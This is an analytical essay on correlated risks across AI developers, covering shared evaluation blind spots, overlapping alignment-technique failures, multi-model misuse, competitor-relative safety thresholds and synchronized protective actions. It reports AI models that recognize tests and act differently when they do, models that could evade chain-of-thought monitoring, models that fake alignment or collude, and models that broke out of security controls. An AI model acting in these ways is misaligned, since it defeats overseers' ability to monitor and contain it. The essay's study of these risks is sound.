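However, developers do much of their testing separately. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, with some outside testing by groups such as the evaluator METR. OpenAI draws on its own users' conversations and trains its models against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. In-house testing may be less independent, but two companies that each write their own tests are less likely to miss the same things.

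Different test questions don't help if the models can tell that they are being tested. In Anthropic's November card, 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had recognized a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. OpenAI also names evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests can show. If both companies' models behave better when they recognize a test, both sets of scores are too high, and neither company can discover this by comparing its scores with the other's.

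Both companies also watch for misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and both found that their new models are better at controlling that text. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor, and OpenAI concludes that models like Astra could evade such monitoring if somebody pushed them to. The developers know about this shared weakness, but it could still hide other problems from both of them.

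### Shared failure modes in alignment techniques

The training methods may overlap more than the tests. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as their developers intend:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
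- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification:** people split hard tasks into parts that weaker models can do, then train a stronger model on the results.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty.
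- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

For each technique they asked whether seven conditions could defeat it:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
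| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Models collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
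| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven failure conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the techniques' common origin, since all three fit into the standard way of training language models and rely on somebody being able to judge the answers. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Bad generalization is the only condition under which both clearly fail.

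The overlap matters because developers increasingly rely on several layers of protection. Like a second vendor, these layers help much less if they tend to fail together.

Dung and Mai reached these judgments by reasoning from the literature and ran no experiments. They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and say that their lists of techniques and conditions are not exhaustive. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which they mark in their table as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion but describe in the text as possibly prone to both. Each entry in the table is a yes, a no or a question mark, so the analysis doesn't estimate how often two techniques would fail together.

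Dung and Mai's analysis compares techniques rather than companies. Human feedback is a standard part of training language models, so developers that rely on it depend on the same assumptions. If people can no longer judge the answers of very capable models, for instance, all those developers have a problem. But their models might still fail on different requests and at different times. The analysis gives a reason to expect developers' failures to overlap, but measuring the overlap would require testing their models on the same requests.

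### Agents that each pass an audit

*Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) presents a theorem about trading that makes the gap between individual and collective safety more precise. It considers N traders who each follow an automated rule. Trader *i* faces changing costs *cᵢ*, such as price movements, and takes a position *πᵢ* in proportion to them. An auditor who sees only the costs and positions calculates their covariance, Cov(*cᵢ*, *πᵢ*), which measures how far they move together. Under certain assumptions, this covariance equals the trader's regret, meaning how much worse the trader does than a benchmark. A trader passes if the covariance is below a set limit.

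Part of each trader's costs comes from a common factor, such as a movement of the whole market, and the rest is independent. The theorem then splits the regret of the whole group in each period into two sums:

total regret = Σ Cov(*cᵢ*, *πᵢ*) + Σ Cov(*cᵢ*, *πⱼ*) for all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*.

The audits cover the first sum. The second pairs each trader's costs with the other traders' positions, and no individual audit includes it. If all the traders are alike, each has regret R, and the common factor accounts for a share ρ of it, the total is

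N × R × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 100 traders and a ρ of 0.3, the total is 30.7 times what an auditor would get by adding up the individual figures. As the number of traders increases, the total can grow without limit even though every trader passes.

The derivation has a gap. Aldridge defines total regret as the sum of each trader's losses on their own position, so no term pairs one trader's costs with another's position. To get the second sum, the theorem needs the extra assumption that traders also bear costs from everyone else's positions. This assumption is reasonable when they all trade the same assets and their combined orders move the price.

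The basic point holds without it, because the same factor appears in the standard formula for the variance of a sum. Suppose each of 100 traders has a position that typically swings by 1 unit. If the positions are independent, their total typically swings by 10 units. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the total typically swings by about 55 units, but an auditor who looked at one trader at a time would see no difference between the two cases.

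Aldridge estimates from American share prices that the multiplier for 100 traders is about 28 in normal years and was about 60 in the spring of 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. These estimates use how closely shares move with the market as a stand-in for how similar the traders are, so they are not measurements of real AI traders.

The variance formula also applies outside trading. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given week. The average is one failure per week, whether or not the failures are correlated. But a correlation of 0.3 between any two companies raises the standard deviation to about 5.5, from about 1 if failures were independent, because the failures bunch together. This is worse for society only if simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones.

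The rest of the theorem is harder to transfer. It assumes that each agent's response is proportional to its costs, and language models do not work that way. Aldridge applied the individual audit to a small neural network that breaks this assumption, and could still classify its trading from its inputs and outputs alone. The theorem about groups, however, still depends on the assumption. Outside markets, there is also usually no price through which one company's position raises another's costs.

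The theorem also does not show that passing an audit makes the group more fragile. In the formula for identical traders, halving everyone's regret halves the total, as long as ρ stays the same. With 100 traders and a ρ of 0.3, ρ would have to rise above 0.61 to cancel the improvement. Individual audits are insufficient in this model, but they do harm only if traders become much more alike in order to pass them.

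### Two safe models that do harm together

Models can also contribute to the same harm without making the same mistake. To do serious damage with AI, a person needs a model with the necessary skill and a model that complies with harmful requests, but these can be different models. A highly capable model may pass its safety tests because it refuses harmful requests. A weaker model with few safeguards may pass because it falls below every dangerous-capability threshold. Both results can be correct even though a person with access to both models has the skill and compliance needed to do damage.

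Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt demonstrated this problem in 2024 in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. In their experiments, a capable model with strong safeguards and a weaker model with few could together produce harmful results that neither produced reliably alone. The models they tested are now out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular model.

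Later work extends the idea from people who deliberately combine models to models that interact by themselves. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that models can fail as a group even when each one follows its rules. One of their examples is a data leak in which every model respects its own access limits. One assistant might reveal that a patient in their forties received a certain diagnosis on Tuesday, and another might reveal who visited the clinic that day. They also cite market simulations in which separately trained agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Their framework is conceptual, and they leave experimental tests for later.

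Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, similarly conclude that a system can behave badly even when each of its components behaves well. They base this on invented scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. In the first, AI agents that trade electricity follow one another and make prices unstable. Darius and colleagues describe research on the subject as only beginning. The evidence that groups of models can fail spontaneously is therefore much thinner than the experimental evidence that people can misuse models in combination.

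Developers can partly guard against people who deliberately spread a harmful project over several chats. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations, and it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk. These measures cannot account for what the same person asks another company's model.

In most cases, safety work on a single model is not enough to prevent misuse that combines models, but it does not add to the risk. Training a capable model to refuse openly harmful requests does not make such misuse easier, and better safeguards on the weaker model make it harder. But good safety scores could accompany a higher total risk in two ways.

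OpenAI reports that Astra is both safer on harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Fewer unnecessary refusals help nearly all users, but they also mean that Astra will do more of the harmless-looking work that a misuser could combine with help from elsewhere, and neither score would measure that risk.

The other involves the decision to release. If a developer releases a very capable model because it reliably refuses harmful requests, people can combine it with any weaker model already in circulation. The safety training didn't cause this risk, but the developer might have held the model back without the good score. To judge such a release, the developer would need to estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools.

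### Where users go after a refusal

A person can try another model when one refuses a request. Anthropic switches models automatically for some requests. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards block a query, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker fallback model. A score for the stronger model alone would have missed all of these attacks, which Anthropic could count because it runs both models.

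If the user goes to a different company instead, no single company can see both the refusal and what the user does next. Anthropic's figures are good evidence of displacement within one company's product, where software switches the model. They don't measure how many people change companies after a refusal, or what those people achieve afterwards. Determined misusers plausibly do switch, since trying another model takes little effort, but this is an inference from incentives.

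When people refused by one model turn to another, the benefit of the refusal depends on how often the other model complies and how much harm it enables. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a strong model, which complies with 10% of them, and each success does 10 units of harm. Everyone it refuses tries a weaker model, which complies half the time, but each success there does only 1 unit of harm. The strong model accounts for 1,000 units of harm and the weaker one for 450. If the developer cuts the strong model's compliance to 1%, the strong model accounts for 100 units and the weaker one for 495. The developer measures a 90% reduction in harm, but the total falls by 59%, from 1,450 units to 595. The developer's metric overstates the benefit of the safety work, though the work was still well worth doing.

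If the second model always complied and were just as useful to misusers, the total would stay at 10,000 units and the work would be wasted. The total would rise only if misusers did more damage with the second model than they would have done with the first. This could happen if they escaped detection. OpenAI says it looks for misuse after the fact and disrupts it, and that protection is lost when a person moves to a model that nobody monitors.

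Honest users also have reasons to switch models. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that were triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Dung and Mai call such a loss of performance a "safety tax" and point out that the higher it is, the stronger the incentive to avoid it. A company frustrated by false alarms may move its AI agents to a model that refuses less but is easier to hijack. By OpenAI's figures, a company that went back from Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol would have about 18 times as many successful prompt injections for the same number of attempts.

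## Safety thresholds set relative to competitors

Because people can turn to other models, a developer may judge a new model only by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from existing models. This can be sensible for a single release. But if every developer does it, total risk can rise substantially even though every release passes the test.

### The case for judging marginal risk

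Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use AI to break into company networks, and existing models help 50 of them succeed. Releasing a new model would raise that number to 52. A test that counted every break-in carried out with the new model might find dozens, because many of the 50 would switch to it. But withholding the model would prevent only two break-ins and would deny it to every honest user.

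A safety threshold set relative to competitors depends on which models count as already available. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users and withdraw the model. A developer that includes a model that a rival runs this way in its baseline is treating a risk as permanent when the rival could still remove it.

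The result of the test can also depend on what each developer expects the other to do. Suppose two developers finish models at the same time. Either model would raise the number of break-ins from 50 to 80, and having both would be no more use to an attacker than having one. If each developer expects the other to release, each concludes that its own model would add no break-ins, and both release. The number of break-ins rises by 30, although each developer can truthfully say that holding back alone would have changed nothing. If each had expected the other to hold back, both models would have failed the test.

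### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 5% to the risk already available. The first release raises the risk from 100 to 105. The next developer measures from 105, so it may raise the risk to 110.25. After ten such releases the risk has reached 163 (100 × 1.05^10), and after fifteen it has more than doubled. Five developers that each release two models a year would reach 163 within a year without breaking the rule.

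Imprecise tests make this harder to notice. If each release raises risk by 5% and testers can detect only differences of 20% or more, each developer can honestly report that its model adds no measurable risk beyond that of the previous release. The increase would show up only if somebody compared the newest model with one from at least four releases earlier, since four increases of 5% compound to about 22%.

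The rule permits this increase but doesn't make it happen. Many releases add nothing to dangerous capabilities, and risk also falls as people repair vulnerable software or get better at spotting fraud. If such defences cut the risk by 5% between releases and each release adds 5%, the risk ends up slightly lower than before.

A fixed baseline prevents the build-up. Suppose no release may take the risk more than 5% above its level on a set date. If the first release uses up that allowance, later models pass only if they add no further risk, so the total stays at 105% of the baseline.

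But if one developer ignores a fixed baseline and raises the risk to 163, every careful developer must still hold back models of similar ability, even though this no longer protects anyone. Holding them back may even do harm, if a careful developer's model would have drawn users away from the reckless one's. A fixed baseline also gives developers a reason to hurry, because it favors whoever uses up the allowance first. And somebody has to choose the baseline date, when the risk may already have been too high.

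A rule could combine the two by limiting each release to 5% and the total increase to 20%. The first three releases could then add the full 5% each, and the fourth could add at most 3.7%. Somebody would have to keep a tally for all developers, since no company can calculate the total from its own tests.

### Clauses that refer to competitors

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under the "Marginal risk" section of the April 2025 version, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its own safeguards more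 protective than the other developer's.

When the clause came out, Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it. They singled out the line "we may adjust our requirements", which also appears in a summary by OpenAI, followed by the conditions for any adjustment.

A company has a motive to use such a clause because safeguards cost money. OpenAI's newer monitoring system, which watches for dangerous activity during training and use, takes about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival without such a system avoids that expense.

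The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents the simplest race to the bottom, because two developers who both followed it could not undercut each other. But if a third developer had no such rule, both could still weaken their safeguards to just above its level. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 80%, this requirement alone would let OpenAI drop to 81%. Attempts to misuse OpenAI's model would then succeed 19% of the time instead of 1%.

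The limit on overall risk might forbid that, depending on how many of those people would otherwise have used the rival's model. This makes the limit the most important condition, but it is also the hardest to check, and OpenAI makes the assessment itself. The word "meaningfully" leaves room for a series of small increases.

Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use the clause. Under the framework, OpenAI should consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The clause's conditions don't apply to this judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

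OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, when OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, it still applied the framework and referred readers to the April 2025 update. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described plans for another framework, built around structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. This approach comes from industries such as aviation, where a manufacturer can't justify a fault by showing that a competitor's planes have the same one.

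Other developers have had similar provisions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which makes the comparison part of how the risk is defined. Companies revise these documents often, so the provisions may have changed since those dates.

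### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic has also argued, in a passage quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

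RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), applies the marginal-risk argument to training with rough numbers: if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when someone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

But every developer can make this calculation about itself. Suppose three companies each believe that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if they develop advanced AI first and 60% if a rival does. None of them will stop on its own, even if all three agree that a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%. They would all gain from an agreement to slow down.

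Critics doubt that Anthropic should be making the calculation at all. In November 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more generally that the company's moral concerns conflict with its financial interests. Karpf notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was very worried about AI but not enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public.

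In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to prevent authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is much weaker than the earlier promise, because it depends on the company's overall view of AI rather than on whether particular safeguards are ready.

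### What a six-week delay changed

The same essay, published on 30 November 2026, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

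The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the six-week delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the delay, and describes this as probably a slight underestimate.

How much Anthropic's rivals offset a delay on its part depends on how close they are. Imagine three developers that would reach some dangerous capability in 12, 13 and 15 months. If only the first delays its work by six weeks, the second gets there before it, and the capability arrives one month later than it would have. If only the second delays, the capability still arrives in 12 months. If both delay, it arrives the full six weeks later. A delay by the leader alone therefore counts in full if its lead is at least as long as the delay, and a lead of a few months would be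 long enough for a six-week delay.

Lifland gives a different reason to expect little effect: Anthropic continued its research while it postponed pretraining. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about competition, and better evidence that postponing one stage of development does little if the rest continues.

Anthropic also announced an experiment that may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law should require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland compares these measures with the delay to pretraining:

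| Measure | Modelled median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed once by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones |

Short waits can have a larger effect because they recur with every new model. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for waits assume that companies keep waiting with each new model throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They consider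 even the longer delay small, explaining that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Each of these figures leaves out part of the benefit of Anthropic's delay. Better security could stop a thief from copying the model and removing its safeguards, and better alignment could make the model less dangerous. Both would reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived just as soon.

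Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. A third replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a deception.

### Restraint through example, coordination and law

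Amodei's essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because they have to compete for staff and customers. The essay's case for restraint therefore doesn't depend on one company's delay changing the total directly. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Amodei writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in those practices.

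Amodei concedes that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best available practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement in safety does not justify the faster race to superintelligence.

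Recent events offer only weak evidence of the effect. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders published their own, calling for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. But OpenAI cannot have been copying the training delay that Anthropic announced in November, because it had already delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and gained access to the internet.

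Companies could also promise to slow down or strengthen their safeguards as soon as named rivals do the same. OpenAI's competitor clause does the opposite by letting the company weaken safeguards when a rival is careless. A company that made such a promise would lose little if its rivals refused, and those rivals could no longer use the excuse that restraint would only put them behind. The promise works only if each company can verify what the others are doing.

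A law that binds every developer addresses the problem more directly, because no company under it can argue that a competitor would release the model anyway. Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside each company, and government power to block dangerous training runs and releases. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish banks that disobey. Companies that invite evaluators in voluntarily face no such penalty.

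A national law has the same limit as a single company's delay. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is 6 months, an American law that slowed progress by 3 months could gain all 3, but one that slowed it by 2 years would gain only 6 months unless China also slowed down. How much this matters depends on how long developers need to make advanced AI safe. Amodei suggests in his essay that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he mentions international agreement only sparingly. Lifland expects the work to take many years and would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a joint slowdown.

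## Protective actions taken by everyone at once

Developers who measure their models against one another's can raise risk over months or years. Companies can also harm one another within hours if they all take the same protective step in response to the same event. In the 1987 stock market crash, falling prices linked such steps. Most uses of AI involve no such price, but something else can link companies' steps, such as a shared update or a backup service with limited capacity.

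### Run or stay

Financial markets offer the closest parallel. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) model human and AI traders who see signs of trouble and each decide whether to "run", by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run reaches the system's resilience, a number between 0 and 1. A trader who runs earns nothing, while one who stays pays *c* and earns *b* only if there is no crisis. The model has no prices, but each trader who runs brings the system closer to a crisis, which hurts those who stay.

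No trader knows the resilience exactly. A trader undecided between running and staying considers every share of runners equally likely. If the resilience is 0.4, that trader sees a 40% chance of no crisis and expects 0.4*b* − *c* from staying. The two choices are equally good when the resilience is *c*/*b*, so a crisis occurs whenever the resilience is below *c*/*b*. If staying costs half of what it can earn, this threshold is 0.5.

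AI changes this in three ways, according to Danielsson and Uthemann. One is that it may estimate the resilience more accurately, which doesn't change the threshold but makes traders act alike. Suppose the resilience is 0.45, just below the threshold. If traders' estimates are off by up to 0.2 in either direction, about 63% of them run. If the estimates are off by at most 0.05, all of them run. Above the threshold, accuracy helps. At a resilience of 0.55, nobody runs with the more accurate estimates, compared with about 38% with the less accurate ones.

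AI systems also draw on similar data and methods, so they give more weight to information they have in common. With enough shared information, the same market can stay calm or collapse, depending only on what traders expect of one another.

Finally, AI can get out faster. In the model, a person who tries to run succeeds with probability *p*, while an AI trader always succeeds. If AI makes up a share μ of traders, the threshold is

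(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

With *c*/*b* at 0.5 and *p* at 60%, the threshold is 0.3 if all the traders are people, 0.4 if half are AI and 0.5 if all are AI. If resilience is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of a crisis rises from 30% with only human traders to 50% with only AI traders. A fast exit is valuable to each trader but makes the whole market more fragile.

Anything that helped people sell faster would have the same effect in this formula, so that part of the argument is not specific to AI. The model also doesn't include time. The lecture slides *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) claim that crises will shrink from days or weeks to minutes or hours, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the model. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to calm markets after small shocks, because an AI that decides to stay may buy what others sell in panic.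 They predict less day-to-day volatility but more extreme crises.

They suggest that central banks commit in advance to step in automatically once prices fall by a set amount. AI traders that factor in this commitment have no reason to join a run that pays only if prices fall further. Danielsson adds that traders could exploit a badly designed trigger.

### AI advisers that sell together

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market of 20 large American shares, with returns drawn from 1990–2022, in which AI agents manage money for ordinary clients. Each agent forms views about the shares, checks its client's risk every day and trades. Some agents follow rules meant to protect the client. Half of all agents cut their holdings when recent price swings grow (a volatility target), and three in ten halve their holdings when the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15%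 from its peak (a drawdown rule).

Kohli's metric, "synchronized liquidation at risk", works like value-at-risk for the agents as a group. Over five days, the agents' own trading pushes the market down by more than this amount only 1% of the time. The metric was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

These figures were 1.47 to 1.90 times as high as with an older kind of automated adviser, which held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates. The ratios are imprecise; at a 5% share of the market, the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79. The agents barely changed ordinary statistics. Annual volatility was 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, compared with 19.5% without them.

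Kohli then tested changes that might reduce the selling:

| Change | Effect on the metric |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers instead of one dominant one | None measurable |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | Up to 12% higher |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% lower |
| Risk rules with different settings for different agents | 52% lower |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading when it gets heavy | 35% lower |
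| The last three together | 63% lower |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients, who all kept a risk limit. So protecting each client and protecting the market conflict much less here than in the two-bank example.

The best remedy depended on the rule the agents followed. Varying the settings cut the selling by 65% when every agent had a volatility target, but made no clear difference when every agent had a drawdown rule. Slower trading worked better against drawdown rules, which make agents sell a great deal at once.

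Adding more providers didn't help because an agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it. Shared views therefore change the prices of individual shares without moving the whole market much, whereas the risk rules make agents sell everything. Kohli accepts the finding by Ross and colleagues that different models behave alike and uses it to set how similar the agents' views are.

The number of providers did matter when a false signal reached only one of them. The signal lowered prices by 1.05% when it reached the agents of a provider with 80% of the market, compared with 0.19% for a provider with 10%. When it reached every provider, prices fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, however many providers there were.

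A supervisor could not see each agent's rules, so Kohli also built an index from figures it could obtain. The index combines the size of the swings in the agents' total trading, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices. In simulated markets not used to fit it, the index explained 56% of the variation in later heavy selling, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. Kohli had included a term for how strongly the agents' selling led to more selling, but the index predicted just as well without it. This suggests that most of the damage came from agents responding to the same signal, and only a small part from selling that set off more selling.

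Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In early 2020, the agents deepened the 39.7% fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, they raised the low point by about 1.5 points, because they had sold early and begun buying again before the market reached bottom. The agents seem to be dangerous when a crash is fast.

These results depend on assumptions about how many agents follow each rule. The agents are simple programs, not language models, and only a formula for how far trades move prices stands in for the other investors. Real investors might buy once prices looked cheap, or sell before the agents did and make the fall worse.

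### Updates that reach everyone

CrowdStrike acted for all its customers at once when it released a faulty update in July 2024, so the failure needed no chain of reactions among them. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) of its investigation, the update supplied 21 pieces of data to software that expected 20. The software tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Four earlier updates to the same file had worked.

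CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. A supervisor who judged the exposure by counting computers would have badly underestimated it, because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft reveals 8.5M Windows computers were affected by CrowdStrike outage* (2024) lists banks, airlines and government services among those knocked offline.

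CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. If it had sent the faulty one to 1% of the machines first and waited, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But staged releases leave the other 99% without new protection while they wait, and they may be attacked in the meantime.

The company also gave customers more control over when they install updates, which gives each customer a reason to let others go first. But if all of them waited one day and nobody tried the update sooner, the same crash would happen a day later. Delays help only if they differ between customers, as with the risk rules in Kohli's simulation.

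### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 looked at first like another joint failure. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give these explanations:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email and the AI assistant Copilot | A server upgrade that failed, in part because of a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
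| 13 November | The US aviation authority's network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

United Airlines and Marriott also had outages. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The outages are therefore not evidence that dependence on AI made these organizations fail together.

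The NSA's outage was indirectly connected to AI. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, which led to urgent calls for updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the patches, including at the NSA. On the day of the outage, US authorities also urged organizations to fix a flaw in Java that a startup had found with the help of AI.

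Organizations have good reason to install patches quickly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use language models to work out from a patch which flaw it repairs. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then in more danger than before it came out. Like a falling price, a new patch makes waiting riskier for everyone at once. But there is no spiral, because one organization's repair doesn't put pressure on the next, and may even protect it.

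Rushing to patch still does harm if careless work breaks more systems, or if more break in one day than the available technicians can handle. It also leaves no time to stop a patch that is faulty for everyone.

### When everyone switches to the same backup

A company whose AI provider fails can switch to another if the second has enough spare capacity. Kohli uses shares of business spending on AI models from December 2025, which are 40%, 27%, 21% and 12% for four groups of providers. These shares give a rough estimate of the capacity needed, if each group is treated as one provider and spending as a measure of use. If the smallest failed and its customers spread across the others in proportion to their size, the others would have to handle 14% more work than usual. If the largest failed, they would have to handle 67% more. Among consumer chatbots, one provider had 80.5% of use in September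 2026, and if it failed, the others would have to handle about five times their normal load.

The following outage scenario is hypothetical. If the remaining business providers could each handle 20% more work than usual, together they could take on less than a third of the largest provider's work. Each company's backup may still have worked when tested, because the test moved only that company's own requests.

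The outcome then depends on how the backup copes with too many requests. If it turns newcomers away, its regular customers keep their service, and those it rejects are no worse off than if they had never arranged a backup. If it accepts everyone and stops working, the arrangement spreads the failure. Suppose half of all companies use vendor A and half use vendor B, and each vendor independently fails on 1% of days:

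| | A given company has no service | Every company has no service |
|---|---|---|
| No backups | 1% of days | 0.01% |
| Backups with enough capacity | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Backups that collapse when overloaded | 1.99% | 1.99% |

In the last case, companies that arranged a backup have doubled their own outages, and the whole group loses service 199 times as often. This is extreme, since a real provider would probably keep some of its service running. But it shows that when a backup is too small, a company can no longer ignore trouble there.

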